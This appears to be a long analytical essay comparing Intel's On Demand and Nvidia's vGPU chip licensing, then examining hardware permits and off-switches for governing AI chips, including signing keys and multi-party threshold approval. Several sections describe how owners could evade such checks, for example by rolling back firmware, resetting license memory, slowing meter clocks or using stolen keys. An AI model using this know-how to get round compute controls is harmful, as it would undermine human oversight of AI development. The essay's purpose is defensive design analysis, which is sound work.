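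On Demand continued on the fifth-generation Xeons but seems to be absent from their successor, Xeon 6. Killian reports that Xeon 6 processors don't have it. Supermicro's *CPU Information* page for the 6700 and 6500 series lists all seven models in one family as not On Demand capable, and has no On Demand column for the other 32. Supermicro also lists all six models in the 6900 series as not capable.

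According to TechSpot, Intel archived its public On Demand repository on November 10, 2025, so outsiders can still copy the code but Intel no longer maintains it. Tom's Hardware, citing Phoronix, reported that Intel had also removed most of the On Demand documents from its website. An Intel support page about On Demand accelerators remains, with a last review date of February 9, 2026.

Intel doesn't appear to have explained why it ended On Demand. TechRadar found little public explanation and no formal announcement. The press inferred the end of the program from the archived code, the missing pages and the feature's absence from Xeon 6, which are good evidence that the program is over but don't establish why.

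### Intel's case for On Demand

Intel's main argument, as Singhal put it, was that customers shouldn't pay for accelerators they might never use. On Demand let them delay paying until they knew whether they would use them.

The value of waiting depends on three prices. Let *F* be the price of a fully enabled processor, *B* the price of the same processor with the accelerator off, and *L* the price of a license later. If the customer thinks there is a probability *q* of needing the accelerator, waiting costs *B* + *qL* on average. Ignoring the benefit of paying later, this is cheaper than buying everything upfront when

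*q* < (*F* − *B*) / *L*.

Suppose that a processor with the accelerator enabled costs $3,000 (*F*), a locked one costs $2,000 (*B*) and a license to unlock it later costs $1,200 (*L*). These prices are invented. Buying the locked processor and waiting is then cheaper on average if the chance of needing the accelerator is below 83%. If the locked processor costs $2,800 instead, that threshold drops to 17%. On Demand could therefore have been a good or a poor deal, depending on the prices.

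On Demand could also simplify the product range. Lenovo offered five upgrades, each of which could be on or off, so selling every combination as a separate model would have required 2⁵ = 32 versions of each basic processor. Some combinations would have made little sense, but the number would still have been large. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Officially Introduces Pay-As-You-Go Chip Licensing* predicted that On Demand would let Intel ship fewer models and let customers upgrade without replacing hardware.

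Customers saw little of that simplicity. Intel still launched 52 models, and several ServeTheHome readers complained that they were hard to tell apart. One had thought the purpose was to make a single line of chips and offer the unlocks on all of them.

Lisa Spelman, who ran Intel's Xeon business, told reporters that a disabled accelerator uses no energy. She compared On Demand to other products, saying "Even a car has become an on-demand type of offering." The example was a poor one because many car buyers have objected to paying extra to unlock features already built into their cars.

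### Paying twice

On Demand required customers who had already bought a chip to pay again to use all of it. Critics immediately compared the program to BMW's heated seats, which had angered drivers in some countries in 2022 because BMW built them into its cars and charged extra to turn them on. Byrne, in *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It*, an editorial for the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, told readers who were outraged at BMW to prepare to be outraged at Intel. A ServeTheHome reader made the same comparison and called the program a waste of engineering and silicon.

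Intel could reply that customers paid less because the accelerator was off, but ServeTheHome argued that Intel wasn't discounting its processors. It compared the program to selling razors at a premium because they can take premium blades. If ServeTheHome is right, *F* − *B* was small and most customers had little to gain from waiting.

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out that accelerators take up room on the chip that Intel could have used for more cores. A customer who never licenses an accelerator therefore gets a processor with fewer cores than it might have had. Patel thought AMD, Intel's main competitor in server processors, could offer customers a choice between a plain processor and one with AI circuits, and advertise that nobody had to pay for unused silicon.

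Some readers defended Intel. One commenter at Tom's Hardware said most of these accelerators hadn't been part of earlier processors, so Intel wasn't taking anything away. Another argued that if a town's phone company could save $10,000 in a year and lose nothing, that was fine as long as buyers knew what they were getting. Both have a point, because a customer who understands the offer and likes the price of the locked processor isn't cheated.

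Intel has also sold chips with disabled parts for years without much protest, as Byrne acknowledged, and it apparently still does. In the Xeon 6 range, the 86-core 6787P has four of each accelerator, the 48-core 6740P has two, and the 72-core 6944P has none. Intel hasn't said how many of the missing units are physically present, but manufacturers commonly make cheaper models by switching parts off. When it ended On Demand, Intel gave up the option to turn them on later. If Intel still sells chips with disabled parts, customers' dislike of them can't fully explain why the program ended.

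### The administrative burden

Byrne predicted that On Demand would probably fade away because of administrative overhead, not anger. Small buyers wouldn't put up with the work involved. Large buyers could spread that work over many servers, but didn't need to upgrade processors after buying them.

To see how this works, suppose that a company spends a fixed amount *A* to learn the process, get approval and test its software. It also spends *a* on each server that it upgrades, and gains *b* per server from having been able to wait. For *n* servers, On Demand is worthwhile only if

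*n*(*b* − *a*) > *A*.

If, for illustration, the fixed cost is $3,000 and each server brings a benefit of $200 but takes $50 of work, the company needs to upgrade more than 20 servers to come out ahead. A business with five servers would lose money. A cloud company with 50,000 would easily cover the fixed cost at that benefit, but it tests its software in advance and knows which processors it wants, so its benefit per server, *b*, may be close to zero. In that case it would lose money however many servers it upgraded.

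Under Lenovo's procedure for On Demand, a company that upgraded 200 two-processor servers after purchase needed 400 licenses and had to cut the power to all 200 machines. It could avoid nearly all of this work by having Lenovo install the licenses at the factory, but a customer that knew what it needed when it ordered could often buy a processor with the features enabled. Most of the administrative work came with later upgrades, which were the main thing On Demand offered that an ordinary product range didn't.

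Byrne was right that the program would fade, and later reports support part of his reasoning. TechRadar reports that large cloud operators showed little interest in paying the fees, while smaller companies were unsure about long-term costs and complexity, but it names no customers and gives no figures. *News Posts matching #Data Streaming Accelerator*, from the hardware news site TechPowerUp, gives a similar account of the cloud companies, saying that at their scale an extra fee for silicon they had already bought made little sense. TechRadar credits TechPowerUp for the story, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

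That claim is plausible. A cloud company that paid $100 per processor to license 100,000 two-processor servers would owe $20 million, so it would have good reason to ask for the accelerators as part of the original deal or to do without them.

Overhead alone can't end a licensing program, though. Nvidia's customers have to manage tokens, leases and license servers, which is more work than installing a file once. IBM's mainframe customers have to track prepaid tokens and activation records. Both groups accept the extra work because they get something they want in return. The more persuasive half of Byrne's argument is that Intel's largest customers had little use for the upgrade.

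Jim McGregor of Tirias Research also expected administrative trouble but thought customers might adjust. He told HPCwire that it would be awkward for a company to decide later that it needed an accelerator, and that businesses would take several years to get used to it. Intel may have ended its program before they had that much time.

### Depending on Intel for the life of a server

Another ServeTheHome reader worried that Intel might refuse to renew a subscription. A customer with a one-time license faced less risk, since nothing in the documented license could expire. But anyone who planned to upgrade later depended on Intel and the server maker to keep selling licenses.

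Intel had promised that customers could add features "at any time throughout the lifecycle of the Xeon processor", a phrase quoted by both ServeTheHome and The Stack. A company that bought a server in January 2024 and planned to keep it for five years would have had more than three years left when Intel archived the software 22 months later. It is unclear whether Lenovo and the other sellers still issue licenses, though Intel still instructs customers on a support page to check whether their model is On Demand capable. If the sellers have stopped, the company has lost the option to upgrade, which may have been why it chose that processor.

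Killian hoped that someone would find a way to unlock the processors without a license once Intel stopped supporting the service. A vendor could make that unnecessary by giving every remaining customer a free license when it closes a program, but Intel doesn't seem to have announced free licenses.

Dependence on the original seller also affects resale. According to Byrne, a customer had to request an upgrade from the server maker or reseller that had supplied the system. Someone who buys a used Xeon on its own may have no relationship with that company, and may have put the processor in another maker's server. Two used Xeons with the same model number can also have different features, and a buyer can't tell them apart without reading the license record. So an owner who has paid for an activation may struggle to get a higher price for the chip. IBM's customers worry less about this because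 they deal with IBM throughout the life of the machine.

### Locked accelerators and missing software

An accelerator is useful only if programs are written to use it. Developers are more likely to support it if most of their customers have it, and customers are more likely to want it once the software exists. One ServeTheHome reader argued that On Demand made this problem worse. In the reader's view, Intel made the accelerators optional to protect itself in case they failed, which made failure more likely.

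The launch models support the argument, since QuickAssist was enabled in only 44% of them and the analytics accelerator in 40%. These are shares of models, not of processors sold, but developers still couldn't assume that a customer with a new Xeon had either accelerator. They could count on ordinary cores in every machine, including machines with AMD processors.

As a compromise, another reader proposed that Intel enable one of each accelerator on every processor and charge for the rest. Customers could then try the accelerators, and some would want more.

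Intel adopted something close to the free half of that proposal. All 39 models that Supermicro lists in the Xeon 6 6700 and 6500 series have at least two of each accelerator enabled, even one with eight cores. ServeTheHome's *Intel Xeon 6700P and 6500P Granite Rapids-SP for the Masses* welcomed the change. The site had argued since 2023 that people would adopt the accelerators more slowly if they had to look up a model number to find out whether their chip had them.

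Intel gave the accelerators to nearly everyone, which is probably the best available clue to its thinking. If it had merely found On Demand too expensive to run, it could have enabled them only in expensive models. Its choice makes sense if it had decided that wide use of the accelerators was worth more than the license fees.

### Complaints about Nvidia

Customers who moved from Nvidia's older GRID K1 and K2 cards to the Tesla M6 and M60 had to start paying for a kind of use that had previously come with the card, a grievance Intel's customers mostly didn't have. The GRID cards had needed no separate software license. Nvidia also gave customers who moved no grace period at first.

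Other complaints are about running the licensing system. The VMware customer's problem was duplicate machines on the license server, not the fee. The H200 NVL customer on Nvidia's forum needed help to find out which licenses came with the cards. Problems like these can leave a company with unlicensed machines even after it has paid for everything it thinks it needs.

Nvidia has since added the grace period and the forced release of stuck licenses. It's unclear how far complaints led to these changes, but the changes reduced the harm to paying customers while Nvidia continued to charge the fee.

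Nvidia's licensing seems to have attracted less public anger than Intel's. When Tom's Hardware reported the end of On Demand, one reader commented that not even Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, charged for features this way. Another pointed out that Nvidia runs license servers for virtualization. Two comments are weak evidence, but the first reader's mistake is understandable, because people who follow processor news buy graphics cards for their own computers, while vGPU licensing affects companies that share GPUs among virtual machines.

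Nvidia still maintains the product, which had reached release 21 by November 2026.

### Why the outcomes differed

The two products differ in several ways that could explain their fates:

| | Intel On Demand | Nvidia vGPU |
|---|---|---|
| What the fee adds | Permission to use a circuit in the processor | Software that shares a GPU among virtual machines, with new releases |
| Alternatives for the customer | A model with the feature enabled, a separate accelerator card, or an AMD processor | Whole GPUs, or another company's GPUs |
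| Typical customer | Companies buying servers, with cloud companies accounting for most of the volume | Companies running virtual desktops, workstations or shared computing |
| Usual payment | Once per processor, or by use | Per concurrent user or per GPU, often by subscription |

**Competition from AMD** made it harder for Intel to charge for unlocking features. AMD's Epyc processors run the same kinds of programs as Intel's, and AMD didn't charge such fees. ServeTheHome thought Intel probably conceived On Demand when it had more than 97% of the server market. By 2023, the accelerators were one of Intel's main advantages over AMD, and charging extra for them gave customers a reason to ignore that advantage. Some could use AMD processors with more cores instead, and others could buy separate cards that did the same job as the QuickAssist accelerator.

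ServeTheHome contrasted Intel's approach with that of cloud companies, which often sell a new service cheaply because customers who build their software around it find it hard to leave. Intel charged for the accelerators before many customers depended on them.

Nvidia was in a stronger position because a company whose programs use CUDA can't easily move them to another maker's GPUs, so an annoying license is less likely to drive it away. IBM's mainframe customers also find it hard to switch, whereas buyers of Intel's $50 upgrade card in 2010 could easily choose another processor. Across the four cases, the licensing lasted where customers would have found it hard to leave, but the cases are too few to establish a rule and differ in many other ways.

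What the customer receives for the fee probably matters at least as much. Suppose, using invented prices, that 16 designers rarely need a powerful GPU at the same time, so they can share four $6,000 GPUs. Buying four instead of 16 saves $72,000. If vGPU licenses cost $250 per designer per year, the company pays $20,000 over five years and still saves $52,000. Customers may resent the price, but they can see that it buys the software that makes sharing possible, which Nvidia has to keep updating for new GPUs and operating systems.

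Intel's one-time license added no hardware or software to the machine. The accelerator was already part of the processor, and the driver was already part of Linux. Intel had spent money designing the accelerator, and it's reasonable to charge for that. But customers expect the price of a processor to cover its design, while they are used to paying for software separately.

The type of customer may also help explain why Intel's program ended while Nvidia's continued. ServeTheHome notes that cloud companies use most server processors. These companies buy in enormous quantities, negotiate their own prices and have engineers who can design around a missing accelerator. Many vGPU customers are IT departments that already manage licenses for operating systems, virtualization software and design programs, so another license server is a familiar nuisance.

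These explanations overlap, and without sales figures we can't measure how much each contributed. AMD's competition may have mattered only because the license offered so little, and cloud companies may have refused to pay only because they had AMD as an alternative. The most likely explanation, on the available evidence, is that Intel charged only for permission to use hardware already in the chip, its biggest customers could refuse to pay, and the accelerators had to be common before they could be valuable.

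Cost-cutting at Intel is another possible explanation. Intel archived On Demand's repository in November 2025, around the same time as about two dozen other public projects, so the archiving may have been part of a general cleanup. But the program's decline had already begun. ServeTheHome reported in February 2025 that Intel had enabled the accelerators across the new Xeon 6 models, and Intel must have planned those models well before then. By the time Intel archived the code, there was no new generation of processors for it to support.

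## What the license checks can withstand

Whether a license check can withstand an owner trying to evade it depends on which parts of the system must work as intended and who controls those parts.

| Part of the system | Intel On Demand | Nvidia vGPU |
|---|---|---|
| License check | Circuits and firmware in the processor | Software in a VM that the customer runs |
| Identity | PPIN, a number in the processor | For offline licenses, a MAC address that the customer can usually change |
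| Record of licenses | Memory in the processor | License server, sometimes on the customer's premises |
| Clock | Not needed for a one-time license | Clocks on the VM and the license server |

Nvidia's customers control most of these parts, while Intel's customers can't override the check even with full control of Linux. Hobbyists have bypassed both Nvidia's vGPU licensing and the limit it placed in 2021 on cryptocurrency mining with some graphics cards.

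Nobody seems to have publicly defeated Intel's check. This is weak evidence that the check is strong, because few people had much to gain from breaking it. Hobbyists rarely own recent Xeon servers, and most programs don't use the locked accelerators. Intel's SGX also relies on protections inside the processor, and researchers have broken them several times. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) calls that record cautionary.

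### Why a weak check can be enough

Nvidia can rely on a fairly weak check because most of its customers are companies that it can audit and sue. Suppose that a company would save *s* by running without licenses, that Nvidia would find out with probability *q*, and that being caught would cost the company *P* in damages, legal fees and lost business. Cheating loses money on average when

*qP* > *s*.

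In a hypothetical case where 1,000 licenses cost $250 each per year, a company that cheats saves $250,000 a year, but with a 20% chance of paying $2 million, its expected loss is $400,000. The license check also helps Nvidia in court. Without a check, a company could run unlicensed software by accident, but it can't easily claim to have disabled a check by accident.

These numbers are very different for a smuggler in a country beyond the reach of American courts. *P* may be close to zero, and *s* is the value of the chips, which would be $30 million for a thousand chips at $30,000 each. The check therefore has to withstand attack without legal deterrence.

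An attack is also a bigger threat if it gets cheaper with repetition. Once someone finds a way around a software check, copying it to 10,000 machines costs almost nothing, whereas an attack that requires opening the chip has to be paid for on every chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) therefore gives priority to stopping attacks that an owner could apply cheaply to thousands of chips.

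### How determined the attacker is

CNAS defines three adversarial settings, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) quotes the definitions in full. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and don't care who finds out.

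Commercial licensing belongs in the minimally adversarial setting, and Nvidia's check is suited only to that setting. Intel's check could probably withstand somewhat more, because controlling the operating system alone isn't enough to defeat it, but Intel's public documents don't show that it could withstand an expensive physical attack.

A smuggling ring that wants to keep buying chips is a covert adversary, while a government that has seized a data center or left a treaty is an open one. The same chip can move between these settings during its life. An honest cloud company might buy it and go bankrupt, and a dishonest buyer might then acquire it. The designer has to choose the protections before knowing who will end up owning the chip.

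Ansari expects commercial firms to look mostly for flaws in firmware and license checks. Well-funded groups outside government could also afford some physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply to corrupt a check. A state could edit a chip's circuits under a microscope, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be too slow to be practical. Ansari thinks the greater danger from states is a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run.

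Ansari concludes that chips don't need to be tamper-proof, as long as cheating costs firms and private groups more than compliance and cheating by states leaves evidence. That seems right for covert adversaries, but evidence is of little use against an open adversary, who doesn't care about being discovered and may not admit inspectors.

### The protections that a permit would need

Petrie's 2024 paper describes offline licensing, in which a signed file gives one chip a limited allowance of computation. It lists the hardware features that would make such a system hard to evade and rates how important each one is. The last column below combines Petrie's reading of Nvidia's documents on the H100, an AI chip, with Ansari's account of a report on the chip by the research organization RAND.

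| Protection | What an owner could do without it | Importance | Evidence for the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified firmware | Load firmware that has no permit check | High | Documented |
| Protection against old firmware | Go back to genuine firmware from before the check existed | High | Documented |
| Memory that the owner can't reset | Use one license again and again | High | Implied, but free space unknown |
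| Unique identity | Use one license on thousands of chips | High | Keys fused into each GPU at the factory |
| Attestation of firmware and license use | Keep flawed firmware or stockpile licenses unnoticed | Medium | Attestation exists, but not of license use |
| Redundant meters | Make the chip undercount its work | Medium | Counters exist, but for debugging |
| Tamper evidence | Alter a chip and still pass an inspection | Medium | None documented |

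**Firmware.** Checking the manufacturer's signature isn't enough, because old firmware has a genuine signature too. The chip therefore stores the lowest version *r* that it will accept, and *r* can only go up. It starts firmware version *v* only if the signature is valid and

*v* ≥ *r*.

Suppose version 10 has no license check and version 11 adds one. Raising *r* to 11 prevents the owner from going back to version 10. If researchers then find a flaw in version 11, the manufacturer can fix it in version 12, but a chip whose *r* is still 11 can run the flawed version indefinitely. An owner who wants to exploit the flaw will not update. Petrie suggests using attestation to confirm that owners have raised *r*, and a regulator could refuse new licenses until they had. Refusing licenses wouldn't help if the flaw let the chip run without one.

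**Memory.** Each chip has to keep a record of the licenses it has used, and its owner must not be able to replace that record with an older copy. Petrie proposes storing it in spare fuses of the kind that already hold *r*, but guesses that an existing chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If every license used up one bit, each license would have to cover about 18 days for 100 bits to last five years, or about three months for 20 bits. Longer licenses would make a regulator wait longer before it could stop a chip.

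Petrie's alternative doesn't need such a record. At each startup, the chip generates a random number and waits for a license made for that number, so an old license won't work. But the chip can't restart until the regulator responds.

**Meters.** An owner can get extra computation from the same license by slowing the signal that the meter counts. Petrie suggests comparing several clocks on the chip and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. Without this penalty, an attacker could keep trying until the readings happened to match. But an honest owner with a faulty clock would also lose the allowance.

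**Tampering.** O'Gara and colleagues distinguish hardware that reveals tampering to an inspector from hardware that responds to it automatically, for example by erasing its keys when someone opens the case. Self-erasing enclosures exist for other devices, but AI chips produce far more heat. An enclosure for them would have to release that heat without giving an attacker a way in, and still let technicians repair the machine.

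False alarms would be expensive too. If each of a data center's 20,000 chips wrongly detected tampering once a century on average, there would be 200 false alarms a year. A system that permanently disabled the chip each time would be hard to sell.

### What Nvidia's chips already have

Petrie's case that the H100 could support offline licensing rests mainly on a short passage in Nvidia's product brief. According to the brief, a security component checks the GPU's firmware before letting it start, blocks old versions and can revoke keys. Blocking old versions requires protected memory, so Petrie infers that the H100 has all the features rated as highly important. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months to develop and that a sturdier version would take six. Offline licensing would probably be simpler to develop than Nvidia's mining limit was, because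 the chip wouldn't have to recognize what kind of program it was running.

The inference is reasonable, but the protected memory may not have room for license records. Nvidia also designed these features for cloud companies whose customers share hardware, and RAND, as quoted by Ansari, warns that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack."

A later paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), identifies the security component used in the startup check as a separate chip made by Microchip. Both this chip and permanent code inside the GPU check the firmware of the GPU's security processor, so replacing the Microchip part shouldn't be enough to get modified firmware accepted. On Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, Nvidia appears to be moving more of the startup process into another security engine on the GPU. Outsiders can't easily judge the startup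 sequence because some of it is hidden inside the hardware.

Blackwell also extends Nvidia's confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data secret from whoever operates the machine, to work across several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted links between GPUs and attestation that lets a remote party check the whole arrangement before trusting it. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing didn't yet work across several GPUs, which would have made it nearly useless for verifying a large training run.

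This mostly strengthens identity and attestation in a permit system. Confidential computing protects data on the GPU, and an owner with no data to hide can run the GPU without it. Neither study of Nvidia's security describes tamper evidence, space for license records, or a meter that the owner can't alter.

### Spreading the check across the chip

A firmware check gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, so that defeating one achieves almost nothing.

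Each block performs some simple but essential task, such as sending data left or right, and has its own allowance. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid license, and falls with every operation. At zero, the block stops doing its task and the chip's calculations go wrong. Each license answers a random 128-bit number that the block has just generated. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years, would use about 3.7 × 10¹³ licenses. The chance that a new number matches any of the old ones is therefore about

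3.7 × 10¹³ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵.

The blocks need only a public key, so they contain no secret to steal. Petrie would build the key into the circuit and place the transistors that check it next to those that do the essential work, so that trying to remove the check might ruin the chip.

Having more blocks makes an attack harder. If an attacker can disable a block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time, the chance of disabling 5,000 blocks without damage is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The attack would also be slow. At a hypothetical rate of one block a minute, disabling 10,000 blocks would take about a week per chip, and 100 machines would need almost two years to unlock 10,000 chips.

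This reasoning applies only to attacks that must defeat each block separately. If all the blocks share a design flaw, an attacker who finds it can defeat 10,000 blocks as easily as one. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs, including one that uses no cryptography. In that design, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer, and each license reveals 50 of them. After 100 monthly licenses, allowing for some restarts, an eavesdropper would know up to half the bits. A forger would then have to guess about 25 unknown bits, which takes up to 2²⁵ attempts. If the block limits attempts to one per second, trying them all would take just over a year.

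#### Estimated cost

Petrie estimates that a compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors per block. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%.

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add circuits to detect disturbances and protections against attackers who infer secrets from a chip's power use. Protection against such attackers matters less for Petrie's main design, which stores no secrets. Even if the blocks were twice as large, they would take up only 1% of the chip, so their size is unlikely to be the deciding factor.

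Reliability could be a bigger problem. Every block is essential, so a fault in any one can spoil the chip's work. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail for this reason alone. Petrie acknowledges that flaws could block legitimate use, but expects the methods chipmakers already use for other components to control the risk.

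The blocks' random numbers also have to leave the data center. Petrie estimates that they total about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 blocks with 16-byte numbers would produce 160 kilobytes. Either amount is tiny for a network, but a company that keeps its data center offline to protect an AI model might object to regularly exporting random-looking data that it can't inspect.

#### What exists so far

Petrie's off-switch is a design with no reported prototype. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but nobody has shown a working one. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies could harden their chips in 18 months to four years. Ansari allows another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

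Wired (2024) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the startup Mithril Security had used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorized use of an AI model. Their November 2023 demonstration controlled access to one model, whereas a permit would control the chip.

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a more recent prototype that is closer to a permit. The prototype puts a hardware gate in front of a small AI accelerator on a reprogrammable chip. A separate board approves each job and encrypts it with a sequence number. The gate checks the whole job, marks the approval as used, and only then starts the accelerator. In tests with a language model, the accelerator ran all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. The gate added about 10 microseconds per job, or roughly two milliseconds for the 210 jobs in one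 pass through the model.

The gate withstands hostile software, including a hostile operating system. But El-Hadedy excludes physical attacks and assumes that untrusted software can't reset or reprogram the chip, since a reset erases the gate's key and its memory of past jobs. An owner trying to evade a permit would have physical possession of the chip and could try the attacks El-Hadedy excludes.

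All these designs also assume that the factory makes the chip as its designers intended. Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes. If someone had altered 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time, but the inspectors would still have to notice the change among billions of transistors. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available ways to check a chip's manufacture and finds that none gives enough protection by itself.

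### Keeping the signing keys safe

Someone who steals a signing key doesn't need to attack any chips. In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ stole internal data from Nvidia, including two code-signing certificates and their private keys. Both had expired, but criminals soon used them to sign malware, because Windows still accepted some drivers with old signatures. The certificates were for signing Windows software, not vGPU licenses or GPU firmware. Still, the incident shows that a leading chip company can lose control of its signing keys, and that an expiry date doesn't help if the device checking the signature doesn't enforce it.

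A permit system depends on keeping at least two keys secret. A thief with the regulator's key can issue unlimited licenses, and one with the manufacturer's firmware key can sign firmware that skips the license check. Petrie also warns that a manufacturer's employee could be persuaded to sign modified firmware or hide a flaw in an official version. Locking the key in a vault wouldn't prevent this, because the employee would be using it in the normal way.

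The damage from a theft of the regulator's private key depends partly on where the chip stores the matching public key. In Petrie's 2024 design, the public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer can replace it through an update, but anyone holding forged licenses has a reason to refuse that update. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuit, so the owner can't tamper with it, but the regulator can't replace it after a theft.

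Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. With 2 million chips and 20 keys, one stolen key would unlock 100,000 chips, ten times the number at which Petrie considers unauthorized use a serious concern. The regulator would need more than 200 keys to keep each batch below 10,000. It would also have to store the keys separately, or a single break-in could expose them all. Petrie also recommends storing keys in tamper-resistant devices and requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can use one.

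An attacker could also destroy every copy of the regulator's keys. No one could then issue new licenses, and all the chips would stop as their existing allowances ran out. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions, although each backup gives a thief another place to try to steal the keys.

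## Who signs the licenses: vendors, governments or several parties

Whoever signs the licenses for AI chips decides which data centers can run. Even if the signing key is safe from thieves, its legitimate holders could use that power against chip owners.

### Who decides now

Nvidia decides through its licensing portal which customers get vGPU licenses, and each customer's administrators decide which VMs can borrow them. Intel probably decided which server maker's key went into each processor, and one signature made with that key was apparently enough to activate a feature. Neither company documents any arrangement in which independent organizations must agree before a license is valid.

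Who signs a license matters little when it covers an optional feature, but an operating license would control the whole chip. Suppose a cloud company rents out 20,000 AI chips at $3 an hour each, and each chip needs a new license every 30 days. If the signer stops issuing licenses, the company loses $1.44 million in rent each day all its chips are idle.

Petrie's 2025 off-switch design keeps a chip running only while new authorizations arrive, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. A signer could therefore stop a chip by refusing an authorization or by issuing it late. If the signer fell behind on its paperwork, it would idle chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. It could also withhold authorizations for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as to collect a debt or win a trade dispute.

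In the earlier paper on offline licensing, Petrie argues that chipmakers probably shouldn't decide who gets a permit, because they have a conflict of interest. A chipmaker might approve a doubtful application to avoid the bad publicity of denying it. It could also have a reason to refuse a good one, since some of Nvidia's largest customers design competing chips. Petrie would have a regulator make the decisions and let chipmakers deliver the permits through servers they already run. Petrie leaves open whether the regulator would be a national agency or a group of countries that had signed an agreement.

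### Requiring several signatures

Requiring several signers is one way to limit the power of each. Suppose an American agency, a Japanese agency and an international body each hold a key, and a permit needs signatures from two of the three. No party can then authorize a chip alone, and neither can a thief who steals one party's key. If one party's computers fail, the other two can keep issuing permits. But any two parties can block a permit by refusing to sign.

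In general, if *t* of *n* parties must agree to permit, then

*n* − *t* + 1

parties can block, because their refusal leaves only *t* − 1 willing signers. The number needed to permit and the number needed to block always add up to *n* + 1. Raising one by a single party lowers the other by one, so a group of fixed size can't make both harder.

To see what this means in practice, suppose that each party has a 10% chance of approving a permit that it should refuse. Suppose it also has a 10% chance of failing to sign one that it should approve, whether through error, malice or an outage. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the parties' mistakes are independent:

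| Rule | Needed to permit | Needed to block | Chance of a wrong permit | Chance of a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |

Under the 2 of 3 rule, the chance that at least two parties make the same mistake is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%, so both wrong permits and wrong refusals are less likely than with a single signer. Requiring all three parties to sign nearly eliminates wrong permits, but more than a quarter of legitimate applications fail.

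A regulator mainly worried about a prohibited training run would prefer to require 4 of 5 signatures. Chip owners would want a lower threshold, since a wrongly refused license loses them a day's rent or ruins a training run.

The benefit disappears if the parties aren't independent. Suppose the three signers are the US Commerce Department, Nvidia and a foreign regulator. If the US government can order Nvidia to sign or refuse, it controls two of the three signatures and can permit or block any chip by itself, even though the system appears to require agreement.

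Votes don't have to be equal. The United States might want a veto over where its chips run, and other countries might want assurance that it couldn't secretly authorize chips for itself. If the United States had two votes, two other countries had one each, and a permit required three, every permit would need approval from the United States and at least one other country. This would suit American export controls, but the United States could still cut the other countries off.

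#### How several parties can share one key

The simplest way to enforce a 2-of-3 rule is to attach separate signatures to each permit and have the chip count the valid ones. The chip then has to store every party's public key. With a threshold signature, the parties instead hold shares of one private key, and any *t* of them can jointly produce an ordinary signature. The chip then has to store only one public key and check one signature.

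A straight line gives the basic idea. Suppose the secret is 7, and someone draws the line

*y* = 7 + 3*x*.

The three parties receive the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two parties can draw the line through their points and find the secret, 7, where it crosses *x* = 0. One party alone has a single point, and lines through that point can cross *x* = 0 at any height. To require a larger number of parties, *t*, the scheme uses a curve that takes *t* points to determine.

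Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which fewer than *t* shares reveal nothing about the secret. The parties can sign without assembling the key, because each computes part of the signature from its own share and they then combine the parts. They should also create the shares jointly, since a party that made the whole key and handed out the shares could keep a copy.

Threshold signatures would fit Petrie's 2025 off-switch well, because that design has thousands of small blocks with a public key built into their circuits, and adding several keys and checks to each block would take up more space. The parties can also replace their shares without changing the public key, which would help if a country left the agreement. The country's old share wouldn't combine with the new ones, although *t* parties that had kept their old shares could still sign together.

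#### When the parties can't agree

A permit system can also fail if the data center can't reach the signers. Petrie suggests making each license last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection. In an emergency, the data center could exchange messages with the signers by satellite or send someone with a storage device.

Political deadlock could last much longer than a network failure. Longer permits would give the parties time to negotiate, but would also let smuggled chips run longer. The parties could sign one emergency permit for each chip in advance and leave these permits with a court or another neutral body. That body could then keep every chip running for the length of a permit, so the parties would have to trust it almost as much as they trusted each other.

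### The firmware key can override the vote

Petrie's 2024 design keeps the permit check and the regulator's public key in firmware, so the manufacturer can replace both. Even if four of five countries must approve each permit, the manufacturer can bypass that requirement on its own.

A government that can give the manufacturer orders has the same power. It wouldn't need to persuade the other countries or steal their keys, and those countries might not find out unless they inspected the chips or checked signed reports of the firmware version.

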